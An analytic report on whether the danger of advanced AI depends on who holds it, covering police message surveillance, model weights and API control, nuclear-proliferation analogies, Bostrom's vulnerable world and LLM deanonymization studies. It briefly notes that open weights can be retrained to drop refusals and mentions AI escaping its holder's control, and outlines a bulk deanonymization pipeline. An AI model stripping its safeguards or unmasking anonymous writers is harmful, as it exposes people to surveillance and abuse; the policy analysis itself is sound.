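# Does the danger of advanced AI depend on who controls it?

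## The question and the background it needs

Advanced artificial intelligence gives whoever controls it new ways to watch people and use force against them. People who worry about this disagree about the source of the danger. Some think the technology itself is dangerous and expect trouble whoever controls it. Others worry about particular governments and groups, above all the Chinese government, and want democracies to stay ahead. The answer affects which countries may buy advanced chips, the terms on which AI companies work for armies, and what rival governments could usefully agree on. Much depends on the *holder* of an AI system, meaning the state, company, group or person with the power to decide how to use it.

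Police work shows the difficulty. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can read a very large number of private messages and summarise what matters in them. Researchers at the Korean National Police Agency tried this with three American models on more than 140,000 messages from phones seized in drug cases, according to *Innovations in Natural Language Processing*, an article in a British police science magazine. Dorset Police, in the south of England, has explored similar software with two universities, under what the University of Warwick's *Digital forensics* calls "strict legal thresholds". Cellebrite, whose phone-hacking tools police use around the world, has built such summaries into its products, according to 404 Media's *Cellebrite Is Using AI to Summarize Chat Logs and Audio*. At a police equipment fair in Beijing, a research institute of China's Ministry of Public Security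 presented a tool that it said had collected more than 30 billion messages from the app Telegram and monitored 70 million accounts. The tool scans for messages about politics and Hong Kong, according to TechRadar's *AI to power China’s policing future*, which relays reporting by the South China Morning Post.

Reading and sorting messages is much the same job in Dorset as in China, but the circumstances differ greatly between countries. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment allows police to review only the data for which they have probable cause, as the civil liberties lawyer Jennifer Granick explains in a statement quoted in Techdirt's *Cellebrite Dumps AI Into Its Cell Phone-Scraping Tool*. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Party's AI* (2025) found that the Chinese authorities use language models to automate censorship and to suppress dissent before it forms. The Korean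 officers also began with phones from particular investigations, whereas the Chinese ministry's tool can reportedly cover every Telegram account with a Chinese mobile number. Coverage that broad is *mass surveillance*, the collection and analysis of information on a whole population rather than on named suspects. Still, a police force that has software for analysing suspects' messages has much of what it needs for mass surveillance, if it can get everyone else's messages. One could therefore attribute the danger to the software or to the police force that uses it.

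On the first view, advanced AI is dangerous in anyone's hands. It makes mass surveillance cheap, along with *autonomous weapons*, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. A government that needs few people to carry out surveillance or fight has few people who might refuse. A more radical version of this view concerns AI that escapes its holder's control altogether. Aaron Scher starts from that danger. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that has long warned of human extinction from AI. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines an international halt that would stop frontier research at both American and Chinese companies.

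The second view is that advanced AI is dangerous mainly when particular actors control it, above all the Chinese Communist Party, which already runs a surveillance state and is not accountable to voters. People who hold this view want democracies to keep a *capability lead*, the time by which one country's best models are ahead of another's. They favour lengthening that lead with *export controls*, legal rules that require a licence before goods, software or access go to foreign countries or persons.

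Many people hold some of each view. *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Dario Amodei, warns that AI for military and political strategy could be misused "in anyone's hands", and that democratic governments might turn autonomous weapons on their own citizens. Amodei still ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the gravest threat and wants to arm democracies with AI, within limits. He is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, competes with Chinese developers and supplies AI to American defence and intelligence agencies. He and Anthropic therefore have a commercial interest in how governments settle the dispute, as do other AI companies that take part in it. Critics of the emphasis on a lead include Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead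 would be far enough and getting no clear answer.

To distinguish these views, this report calls a risk *holder-independent* if it stays serious whoever holds the capability, and *holder-dependent* if its size depends mainly on the holder's aims, record and legal limits. The same technology can pose both kinds of risk.

### Weights, compute and access

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given date. A model soon loses this label as better ones appear, but it keeps all its abilities.

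Developers train a model by running a program that works through an enormous quantity of text and other data, adjusting a long list of numbers until the model's predictions are good. The finished numbers are the *model weights*. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them, according to The Wire China. At one byte each, they would fit on a consumer hard disk. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it, for instance by training it further until it complies with requests its developer taught it to refuse.

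Running a model of that size is another matter. It takes *compute*, the processing power of specialised chips, which developers need both to train models and to operate them. Few companies can make the best of these chips, and most of them sit in large data centres. The chips that trained a model can afterwards run it, and Amodei expects the hardware behind a future, more powerful model to run millions of copies at once. Somebody with the weights and a handful of chips therefore has a model that can do only a little work at a time. Somebody with a data centre and no weights is in the position of a landlord, able to shut the tenant out but not to do the tenant's job. (A government that seizes the building with the weights inside gets both.)

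Most users have neither weights nor compute. They reach the model through an *API*, or application programming interface, which lets their software send requests to servers that the developer runs or rents and receive answers. The weights stay on those servers. The developer can inspect requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. It can also give some customers access that others don't get. Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is the same underlying model as the company's general product, Claude Fable 5.2, with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic restricts it largely to organisations that pass a verification programme, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

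The developer of an *open-weight model* gives up this control, because anyone may download the weights. "Open source" is a stricter term, which under the usual definition also requires information about the training data. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Firefox maker Mozilla, examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included this information. Its absence hardly matters to the question of who controls a model, because the weights are enough to run it and no developer can call them back.

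An incident from early 2025 involved both arrangements. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, banned a group of accounts that probably originated in China. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) reports that some of the users had been drafting sales pitches for a tool to monitor social media abroad, particularly calls to attend protests about human rights in China. The pitches described passing the results to Chinese authorities, which OpenAI could not verify. Someone used another account to repair the tool's code with ChatGPT. OpenAI could end this use of ChatGPT by closing the accounts, but the model named in the code was mostly a small version of Llama, which the American company Meta had released with open weights. OpenAI could not see whether or where anyone ran it, and Meta had no account to close. Later that year OpenAI acted against more accounts, apparently linked to Chinese government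 bodies, whose users had asked for proposals for large monitoring systems. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) treats these requests as the work of individuals more than of institutions.

A customer with API access can also collect many of a model's answers and train a second model on them to copy the first one's abilities. This is called *distillation*, and it leaves the customer with weights of its own. Many observers believe that Chinese developers owe much of their recent progress to distillation, though several of those developers deny this, as noted in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

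### Kinds of holder

The United States and China differ from other states because each has leading developers within its borders and the means to pressure them. A second group of states has large data centres but no frontier developer, often because foreign companies built there. Amodei points out that such a government could seize the data centres and run the models inside, although this would not enable it to produce better models.

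AI companies are also holders. They train the models and decide what the models will refuse, and some of them reach hundreds of millions of people, but they lack a state's police, army and legal authority. Armed groups, including terrorists, and private individuals have far fewer resources, but an open-weight model or an ordinary API account may be enough for a particular purpose. Scher lists actors who might break a ban on frontier research, from secret state projects to "rogue academics".

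More than one party may control a system. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Vanderbilt University, 2026), a study of documents from the Chinese company Geedge Networks, reports that the company has exported surveillance systems to Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan, and that its research teams have explored using language models to interpret intercepted data. The buyer chooses whom to watch, but Geedge or Beijing could also have some control over the data if the equipment contained a backdoor. The study raises this possibility but says the documents contain no sign of it.

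### Proliferation

Much of the argument borrows the word *proliferation* from nuclear arms control. CFR Education's *What Is Nuclear Proliferation?* says the word commonly means the "spread or increase" of nuclear weapons. Specialists call it horizontal proliferation when a state without nuclear weapons acquires them, and vertical proliferation when a state that already has them builds more or better ones. The former American diplomat Richard Haass writes in Project Syndicate's *The Other Proliferation* that the vertical kind, under way in China, Russia and the United States, may now be more dangerous. Writers on AI mostly mean the horizontal kind, the spread of a dangerous capability to more holders. A rule against horizontal proliferation lets present holders keep what they have, so anyone who thinks AI is dangerous whoever controls it will find the rule incomplete.

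In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang propose that states keep AI chips and model weights from rogue actors, much as the Nonproliferation Treaty united governments in keeping fissile material from terrorists. The comparison fits hardware best. Few states have ever been able to enrich uranium on an industrial scale, and few actors today have the compute to build advanced models. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) put the combined share of the United States and China at more than two-thirds of the world's compute.

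The nuclear comparison fits model weights badly. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, estimates that nine states had 12,187 nuclear warheads between them in January 2026. It can make that estimate because a warhead is an object made of scarce material, and a state that gives one away has one fewer. Copying a file of weights leaves the original in place, and further copies are just as easy to make, so nobody can count the copies of a published model. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, add that companies have a commercial reason to spread their models widely, and that the strategic value of AI comes by degrees, whereas a state either has the bomb or does not. AI also has no equivalent of the line between a power station and a weapons programme, since the same model can sort a detective's phone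 evidence and summarise a novel.

Even the distinction between horizontal spread (to new holders) and vertical spread (larger arsenals) applies oddly to AI. Anyone with one copy of the weights has the capability and can run as many copies as their chips allow, so compute determines the size of the arsenal. Counting chips has limits, however. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the new methods in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from experiments needing less than the equivalent of eight H100s, a standard data-centre chip, and he knows of no technique that could reliably find every cluster that small.

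The nuclear record can still be useful despite these differences. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, lists similar differences, along with the speed of AI progress and the dominance of private companies, but still finds lessons in the failures of nuclear governance. One such failure is the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. Researchers cite its collapse as a warning against AI agreements that lock in one side's technological advantage.

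### The position in December 2026

American companies make the most capable models that the public can use. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads, and Tom's Hardware also places OpenAI, Google and Meta ahead of every Chinese developer. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offer the flagships they released in November only through their own services and partners, without downloadable weights. The best open-weight models are Chinese, though Lambert (2026) recalls in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that a few years ago they were almost always Meta's Llamas. The strongest is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about three months behind the leaders on the measure that Raschka (2026) uses in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* and further behind on others. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scores lower than Kimi. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*,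 Gul (2026) counts three frontier champions in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China. Not all the Chinese developers publish their weights. Alibaba, for example, offers its newest large model, Qwen4-Max, only through an API. All these rankings cover released models only, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

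## What it means for a risk not to depend on the holder

When people call AI dangerous in anyone's hands, they may mean that every holder is equally dangerous, that no holder is safe enough, that there will be too many holders, or that the holders will push one another into dangerous behavior. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others. An accident in a well-run laboratory shows that careful people can do harm, but it hardly shows that they do as much harm as careless ones. Two governments may enter a dangerous race even if either would be harmless alone.

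### Four readings

All four claims use the *expected harm* from a holder, which is the probability that the holder causes a disaster in a given period multiplied by the size of the disaster. A government with a 1% chance each year of causing a million deaths has an expected harm of 10,000 deaths a year.

On the *strong reading*, replacing any holder with another would leave the expected harm unchanged. Few people would explicitly defend this about AI, though the slogan suggests it. Two holders who differ in care or malice are enough to refute it.

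On the *threshold reading*, a risk is holder-independent if expected harm is unacceptably high for every holder, including the best, even though it is higher for some than for others. A chemist carrying a bottle of nitroglycerine on a crowded bus is safer than a child carrying one, but the risk is too high in both cases. "Every holder" has to mean everyone who might realistically get the technology, since a perfectly wise and careful holder could safely own anything. The reading also needs a limit on acceptable risk, which depends partly on what people get in return for it. Two people can therefore agree on all the probabilities and still disagree about whether a risk depends on the holder.

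On the *numerical reading*, total risk rises with the number of holders, even if each is careful. Each holder's own risk may be well below any reasonable limit, just as each driver's may be.

On the *structural reading*, the harm comes from competition among holders. The term comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019). In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, they observe that most analysts sort the risks into misuse, where a person does harm with AI, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Both categories focus on a single agent, a criminal or an engineer, whose better behaviour would have prevented the harm. In many situations, they argue, the level of risk would stay about the same if one agent behaved differently. Similarly, after an avalanche it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

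Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the railway as a historical example. On one account of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to turn a crisis into a general war that few of them wanted. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. AI might create similar pressure by analysing enough data to find missiles and submarines that used to be safely hidden. A state that feared losing its ability to strike back would then have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if it wanted only to defend itself. The resulting war need not involve any AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this is.

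Competition can also be an underlying cause of what looks like an ordinary accident. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. The engineers feared that an overly sensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and a new chief executive was reportedly thinking of closing their unit. More cautious engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

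Structural risk depends partly on the holders, because who they are affects whether they compete. Britain and France both have nuclear weapons, and neither prepares for war with the other. Replacing both of two rivals with gentler governments might reduce the risk a great deal, though replacing only one may do little while the other still fears it.

### How many holders, and which ones

Suppose ten holders each have a 1% chance per year of using some capability catastrophically. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. For a single holder who is five times as reckless, the chance is 5%. Over ten years, the chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, for the ten careful holders and 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, for the reckless one. Even six careful holders would together pose a greater risk than the reckless one.

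If the holders in a group have yearly probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). This chance depends separately on the number of holders, which sets how many factors are in the product, and on who they are, which sets the size of each factor. Both matter in a mixed group, where the probabilities differ between holders.

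| Holders | Chance of a catastrophe in one year | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| One at 5% | 5.0% | 40% |
| Ten at 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| Nine at 1% and one at 5% | 13.2% | 76% |
| The same group without the reckless holder | 8.6% | 60% |
| The same group without one careful holder | 12.3% | 73% |

Taking the capability from the reckless holder reduces the yearly risk by 4.6 percentage points, about five times as much as taking it from a careful one. A given effort therefore does the most good when it is directed at the worst holder. But the nine careful holders who remain pose more risk together than the reckless one would alone.

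These figures assume that the holders' catastrophes are independent, so that a catastrophe caused by one holder doesn't change the chance that another causes one. Real holders may face the same crisis at the same time. If all ten always caused catastrophes in the same years, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe would fall from 9.6% to 1%, but there would be ten catastrophes in any year that had one. With each holder at 1%, no pattern of correlation can raise the chance above 10%. The figures also treat every catastrophe as equally large and leave out harms that build up gradually, as the harm from surveillance may.

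The assumption of constant rates is even more doubtful. Holders may learn from near misses, or grow complacent after years without one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to picturing AI as a roll of dice with a fixed probability of disaster. In his view, the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, such as how carefully a developer trains a model and whether it will hold back one that looks unsafe. Risk then depends on how the holder behaves, which can change, as well as on who the holder is. He nevertheless insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

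Rates may also depend on the number of other holders. A race could raise everyone's rate, while fear of retaliation could lower it. If a lone holder's rate was 5%, and gaining a rival left both with rates of 1%, then adding a holder would have cut the total risk to about 2%, contrary to the numerical reading.

### Whether technology is neutral

Philosophers disagree about a related question, whether technology is morally neutral. According to the *neutrality thesis*, tools contain no moral values, and only what people do with them is good or bad. The thesis seems to support the view that the danger comes from the holder.

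Most philosophers of technology reject the view that technology is value-neutral. Its best-known defender is Joseph Pitt, in *“Guns Don’t Kill, People Kill”* (2014). *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* by Miller reconstructs his argument as follows: an artifact can embody a value in any interesting sense only if we can observe the value in it, and we never can. Pitt says that in the blueprint of a road bridge, for example, he would find numbers for heights and depths, none of which is recognisably somebody's value.

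Pitt chose a bridge because of a famous essay by the political theorist Langdon Winner, *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). It describes some two hundred low overpasses on Long Island, a few with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Robert Moses, who built New York's parkways, reportedly wanted them low so that twelve-foot buses could not pass. Poor and Black New Yorkers, who mostly travelled by bus, would then have trouble reaching his park at Jones Beach. Historians have disputed the story. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, points out that this hardly matters to the philosophical argument, because Pitt claims that artifacts *cannot* embody values, and even an imaginary bridge can serve as a counterexample to a claim of impossibility.

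Miller also thinks Pitt's definition of a value makes his conclusion too easy to reach. Pitt defines a value as someone's endorsement of a state of affairs, and no lump of concrete could contain an endorsement. Miller proposes instead that an artifact embodies a value if its function is value-laden, it needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and those features have no other reasonable justification. High bars that divide a city bench into seats, and so prevent homeless people from lying down, are a good candidate. Heyndels agrees with Pitt that we must be able to detect values, but replies that we can do so by finding out what an artifact is for. A purely physical description would omit this purpose, and so would not identify a bench as a bench.

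The critics seem to have the better argument, but the dispute settles less about dangerous technology than one might expect. Software that reads private messages could be neutral in Pitt's sense and still be dangerous with every government, if every government had some harmful use for it. An object designed for a wicked purpose might be harmless with nearly everyone. It is more useful to compare different objects in the same person's hands. *Technologies Have Biases*, a short essay on Edge, makes such a comparison when it remarks that guns are more biased toward killing than pillows, although people have killed with both. The same murderer is more likely to succeed with a gun than with a pillow, though this comparison doesn't measure how dangerous the murderer is in the first place.

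Winner offers a distinction that bears more directly on AI. Some technologies require a particular arrangement of power to work, while others are only "strongly compatible" with one. His clearest example of the first kind is the atom bomb, which needs a rigid, centralised chain of command whether its owner is a democracy or a dictatorship. Solar power suits local and democratic control, as its advocates claimed at the time, but a dictatorship can use it too.

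He also separates conditions inside a technical system from conditions in the society around it. Democracies can keep a strict hierarchy around their bombs and an open society elsewhere, though they have to work at it. In other cases, the need for control spreads beyond the system. If power stations ran on recycled plutonium, terrorists might steal some, and governments would have a reason to use background checks, wiretaps and informers on ordinary citizens. The pressure to use these measures would grow with the amount of plutonium in use, even under a government that valued civil liberties.

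The distinction separates two claims about AI that are often treated as one. Software that reads everyone's messages suits an authoritarian government because it saves the government from employing thousands of readers, but it doesn't follow that the software requires such a government. The Korean police trial, which was limited to phones from particular investigations, is evidence that the software doesn't require an authoritarian government, but not that it is unsuited to one.

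### Bostrom's vulnerable world

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, develops the numerical and structural readings most fully. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, or beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We can't put a ball back. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the *semi-anarchic default condition*. In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from breaking the law, no world authority can reliably solve global problems, and people have a wide range of motives, including a few people, the *apocalyptic residual*, who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.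 Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade. Bostrom argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim that it is true.

He distinguishes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable.

In a *Type-1* vulnerability, destruction becomes too easy. Bostrom imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Hardly anybody wants to destroy a city, but the expected number of people who would do it is that small fraction multiplied by the number who could. If the fraction is one in a million, nine holders give almost no cause for alarm, but a billion holders include about a thousand who would do it. The numerical reading is most convincing here, because the argument assumes nothing about any particular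 holder's character.

In a *Type-2a* vulnerability, a few powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have incentives to do it. Bostrom's example is a world in which either nuclear superpower could safely destroy the other by striking first. The leaders need not be unusual people, since almost anyone would share their motive, fear of the other side's attack. In a *Type-2b* vulnerability, a great many actors each do slight damage for ordinary reasons, as drivers and farmers do when they emit greenhouse gases, and the damage adds up to devastation. Both types are structural, although the second doesn't require anyone to be competing for victory.

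The remaining kind, *Type-0*, is a technology with a hidden danger, so that people use it in good faith and destroy themselves by bad luck. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and correctly concluded that it would not. In 1954, American scientists predicted that a thermonuclear test called Castle Bravo would yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. If the Los Alamos physicists had been wrong about the atmosphere, it would have made no difference who set off the bomb. This is about as close as a realistic example gets to the strong reading, though a more patient holder might have spent longer checking the calculation. Some people fear that advanced AI may be of this kind.

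Bostrom's remedy for Type-1 vulnerabilities raises a difficulty for anyone who worries about AI and surveillance, because it would make the character of the holder matter more. He argues that a state would need very effective preventive policing to stop every member of the apocalyptic residual, and that the worst inventions might require ubiquitous real-time surveillance. That would leave fewer people able to cause a catastrophe, but it would give extraordinary powers to whoever runs the surveillance. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), a response to an early version of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

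### A smallpox sample, a nuclear weapon and a lock

Vaccination had eradicated smallpox by 1980, and two laboratories, one American and one Russian, keep the official stocks of the virus. The strong reading fails for a smallpox sample, because a guarded laboratory is less likely to release the virus than a group that wants an epidemic. The threshold reading fits better. Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham, caught the disease and died in 1978, although nobody there meant any harm. Few countries would gain much from having a sample, so it seems reasonable to tolerate very little risk. The numerical reading fits best, because each additional freezer of samples is another place from which the virus could escape or be stolen.

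The more damage one holder can do, the fewer holders the world can tolerate. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people who work for a year. If they produced one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive even if several such teams existed. But a single team could kill billions if it produced a germ that needed only one release, and Bostrom expects that civilisation would then probably last only a few years.

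Unlike smallpox, nuclear weapons are something states have strong reasons to want. The strong reading fails here too, because governments differ in their aims and in how well they guard their weapons. People who favour abolition accept the threshold reading. The structural reading has the best historical support. According to Bostrom, American war plans leaned much further towards striking first in a crisis before the mid-1960s than after, when both superpowers had forces that could survive an attack, notably missiles on submarines. The danger changed, even though the holders were the same and their arsenals were not shrinking, because neither side could expect to win by striking first.

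None of the four readings holds for a lock. The harm depends on who uses it, since a lock can protect a family at their front door or imprison someone in a kidnapper's cellar. Giving locks to more people does not make a catastrophe more likely. Locks do create a little competition between households, because a burglar who finds one house locked may try the house next door, but that competition is tolerable.

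A frontier model can resemble any of these three. Helping to make a pathogen is something like the smallpox sample, planning an attack on a rival's missiles is more like the nuclear weapon, and finding faults in one's own software is like the lock. So it makes sense to apply the readings to one capability at a time.

### The dispute over nuclear proliferation

Political scientists had this argument about nuclear weapons long before anyone had it about AI. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist of international relations, begins by separating two common fears: that more nuclear states mean more chances of nuclear war, and that the danger varies with the character of the new states, which may be irresponsible or badly run. He rejects both and concludes that more nuclear states might be better.

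Waltz argues that a government may start a conventional war on a careless guess, as he thinks Britain and France did in the Crimean War, because it expects to survive a defeat. Against a nuclear state, it risks the destruction of its own cities, and leaders do not need to be especially wise or estimate the balance of forces precisely to understand this. A state defending its own territory is also likely to be more determined than one trying to take it, which makes its threat of retaliation easier to believe. Waltz therefore expected any state to be cautious when another could strike back, and he cites the caution of Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis. The United States, the only country to have used atomic bombs in war, did so when no other country had them. In terms of the worked example, Waltz denies that each holder's rate is constant, because he thinks it falls when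 others can retaliate.

Waltz also argued that unstable governments rarely manage the long, expensive work of building a bomb, and that rival factions in a coup would have trouble choosing a target for one. He thought that a nuclear weapon fired in a civil war would be a national tragedy rather than an international one. He still did not want nuclear weapons to spread quickly, and he considered the slow pace fortunate.

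The political scientist Scott Sagan replied in *More Will Be Worse*, a chapter revised from a 1994 article. He writes that stable deterrence has three requirements in practice: a state must not attack its rival while the rival is still building a bomb, both must have forces that can survive a first strike, and neither may fire by accident or without authority. Waltz expects states to meet these requirements because doing so is plainly in their interest. Sagan answers that the people in charge of the weapons belong to military organisations, which follow routines, compete internally and pursue narrow goals. Officers are more likely than civilians to favour a preventive war, for example, partly because they are trained to aim for victory and leave the aftermath to politicians.

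Sagan looks for evidence first in the United States, which is a hard test for his theory because civilians there have strong control over a highly professional military. If organisations fail there, he reasons, they will probably fail more often elsewhere. His position is therefore a version of the threshold reading that also takes the number of holders into account. He thinks no army is reliable enough, and that armies under weak civilian control are worse. He includes the superpowers in this, and compares their survival of the Cold War to walking across thin ice. He even proposes that America and Russia imitate some newer nuclear states, which keep small arsenals and store parts of the warheads away from the missiles.

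A post on the blog Arms Control Wonk, *Kenneth Waltz* (2009), calls the debate an unfair fight because Sagan has to be right only once, while Waltz has to be right every time. For Waltz's optimism to hold over a century, the chance of failure must be close to zero for every nuclear state, and the historical record cannot show that it is. If the overall chance of a nuclear attack had been 5% a year since 1945, the world would have had less than a 2% chance of getting through the following 81 years without one. At 1% a year, the chance would have been about 44%. The absence of an attack in that period is therefore strong evidence against a 5% rate but hardly any evidence against a 1% rate, which would still make an attack more likely than not over the next century.

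Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who had studied American weapons scientists, questioned the focus on particular holders in *Nuclear Weapons and the Other in the Western Imagination* (1999). Western commentators commonly argued that poor countries could not afford the bomb, that deterrence between them would be unstable, that they lacked the technical skill to keep weapons safe, and that their governments were too immature to have them. Gusterson replied that similar complaints applied to the established nuclear powers, which had poor citizens, weapons accidents and impulsive leaders. He considered it a double standard to worry only about other people's bombs, and called this nuclear orientalism. Waltz, in a passage that Sagan quotes, similarly accuses many Westerners of seeing the people of the Third World as "lesser breeds".

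This objection works against any claim that rests on geography or reputation. Someone who gives up the double standard still has to choose between trusting new holders as much as old ones, as Waltz did, and trusting none of them. But the objection does not show that all holders are alike. A claim that one government is more dangerous than another can survive if it rests on criteria the speaker would also apply at home, such as whether courts can stop the leader and what the government has done with similar powers before.

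### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Waltz's optimism depends on slow spread. By his count, seven states got the bomb over 35 years, and each had time to work out how to live with it. Published model weights can reach thousands of new holders within hours, and since nobody can count the copies, the number of holders in the worked example can only be guessed. In his opinion essay *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Ferguson (2026) makes the same point about AI weapons. Drone designs, explosives, chips and open models are already widespread and easy to hide, and he doubts that the great powers could fully control them even if they agreed to try. But he expects the largest powers to keep decisive advantages, because huge fleets of drones need factories and data centres.

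Deterrence also requires someone who can strike back. A government that uses AI to watch its own citizens has attacked no foreign state, and an anonymous group with a downloaded model may have no territory to threaten. Even between states, AI weapons may be less stabilising than Waltz believed missiles were. He noted that a better missile on one side does not make the other side's missiles obsolete, because missiles do not have to fight each other. Battleships did, and in 1906 a new British design, the Dreadnought, outclassed the older ones. AI-controlled drones are more like battleships. Ferguson argues that only AI-enabled defences can stop an attack by ten thousand AI-enabled drones. If he is right, even a modest lead could matter in war, and rivals would have more reason to race than two countries that can already destroy each other.

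The threshold reading has to account for civilian use. Warheads have no civilian benefits, so the public can set the acceptable risk of another country having one very low. A country that acquires a frontier model may get better medicine and cheaper software, along with new means of repression. A limit that ignored these benefits would rule out many ordinary technologies, including cars.

Horowitz and Kahn point out that the strategic value of AI also comes in degrees. This complicates both Amodei's comparison of selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and proposals to copy the nuclear non-proliferation regime. How much a chip adds to what a buyer can do depends on the chips, models and engineers the buyer already has. Anyone who calls AI too dangerous for a given holder, or for all holders, therefore has to say which capability they mean and how much of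 it.

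## Mass surveillance: what AI changes for any government

People who call AI dangerous in anyone's hands have a fairly exact argument about mass surveillance. It has four premises:

1. Governments could not watch everybody in the past, because watching, reading and enforcing took too many people.
2. AI removes most of that labour.
3. It does so for any government with enough data and compute.
4. Laws that limit surveillance took the need for labour for granted, and without it they limit very little.

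If all of these are true, every government gains a power that few could once afford, and its people depend on its restraint. Governments would still differ in how they used the power, so the argument supports at most the threshold reading, in which even the best holder poses too much risk.

### The people it used to take

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, roughly one for every 180 people in the country, and well over 150,000 informants. Its officers steamed open letters and typed up tapped telephone calls, but most conversations still went unrecorded. Few governments have been willing to pay for surveillance on this scale. US Supreme Court Justice Samuel Alito made the general point in a 2012 case about a GPS tracker that police had used to follow a car for four weeks. Before computers, he wrote, the greatest protections of privacy were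 "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical".

Relying on human labour also limits a government, because the people who do the work can refuse. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. The authorities had assembled police and troops, but local officials held them back. The government did not lack information, since the Stasi knew a good deal about the opposition by then.

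Leipzig also suggests an objection to the argument, since software that reads letters does not arrest anybody and prisons still need guards. *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (Olvera, 2024) reports an answer from Martin Beraja, an economist at MIT. He says AI monitoring gives a poor autocracy the deterrent effect of a patrol without a patrol force to pay or manage. Such governments may even come to look less violent, he says, because they discourage unrest before it starts. A government that can prevent a march from forming does not have to rely on its soldiers being willing to fire on the marchers.

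Another objection is that surveillance was limited by a lack of records as well as a lack of labour. Most of what people did in 1989 left no record. Mobile phones, card payments and cheap cameras changed that well before language models existed, and intelligence agencies were soon collecting far more than their analysts could read. Much of the change therefore came from easier collection, and AI lets a government work through the resulting backlog.

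### What language models can do

The best evidence that AI removes the labour comes from experiments on tasks that used to need a skilled investigator, such as finding out who wrote an anonymous text. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so the researchers already knew who they were. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and handles. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify the person. It named 226 of the 338 (67%) correctly, named the wrong person in 25 cases, and declined to guess in nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

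The researchers also built a system for searching in bulk. One model extracts identifying details from a person's writing. The system turns these into a list of numbers and finds the 100 most similar profiles in a database, then other models pick the most likely match and rate their confidence in it. The researchers tested the system by matching 987 LinkedIn profiles to a pool of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When 99% of its matches had to be correct, it found the right account for 45% of the people. An older statistical method, adapted from an attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, found it for 0.1%.

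Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their accounts to their real names are not hiding, so they are probably easier to find than a careful dissident. The system did worse on some of their harder tests. When they split each Reddit user's comments about films into two artificial accounts and tried to match them on film opinions alone, the system matched only 2.8% of users at the same level of precision. The amount of writing mattered a great deal. At 90% precision, the system matched 3% of users whose two halves had one film in common and 48% of those with ten or more. People who write little are still fairly safe, but journalists usually write a lot, so this protects them less.

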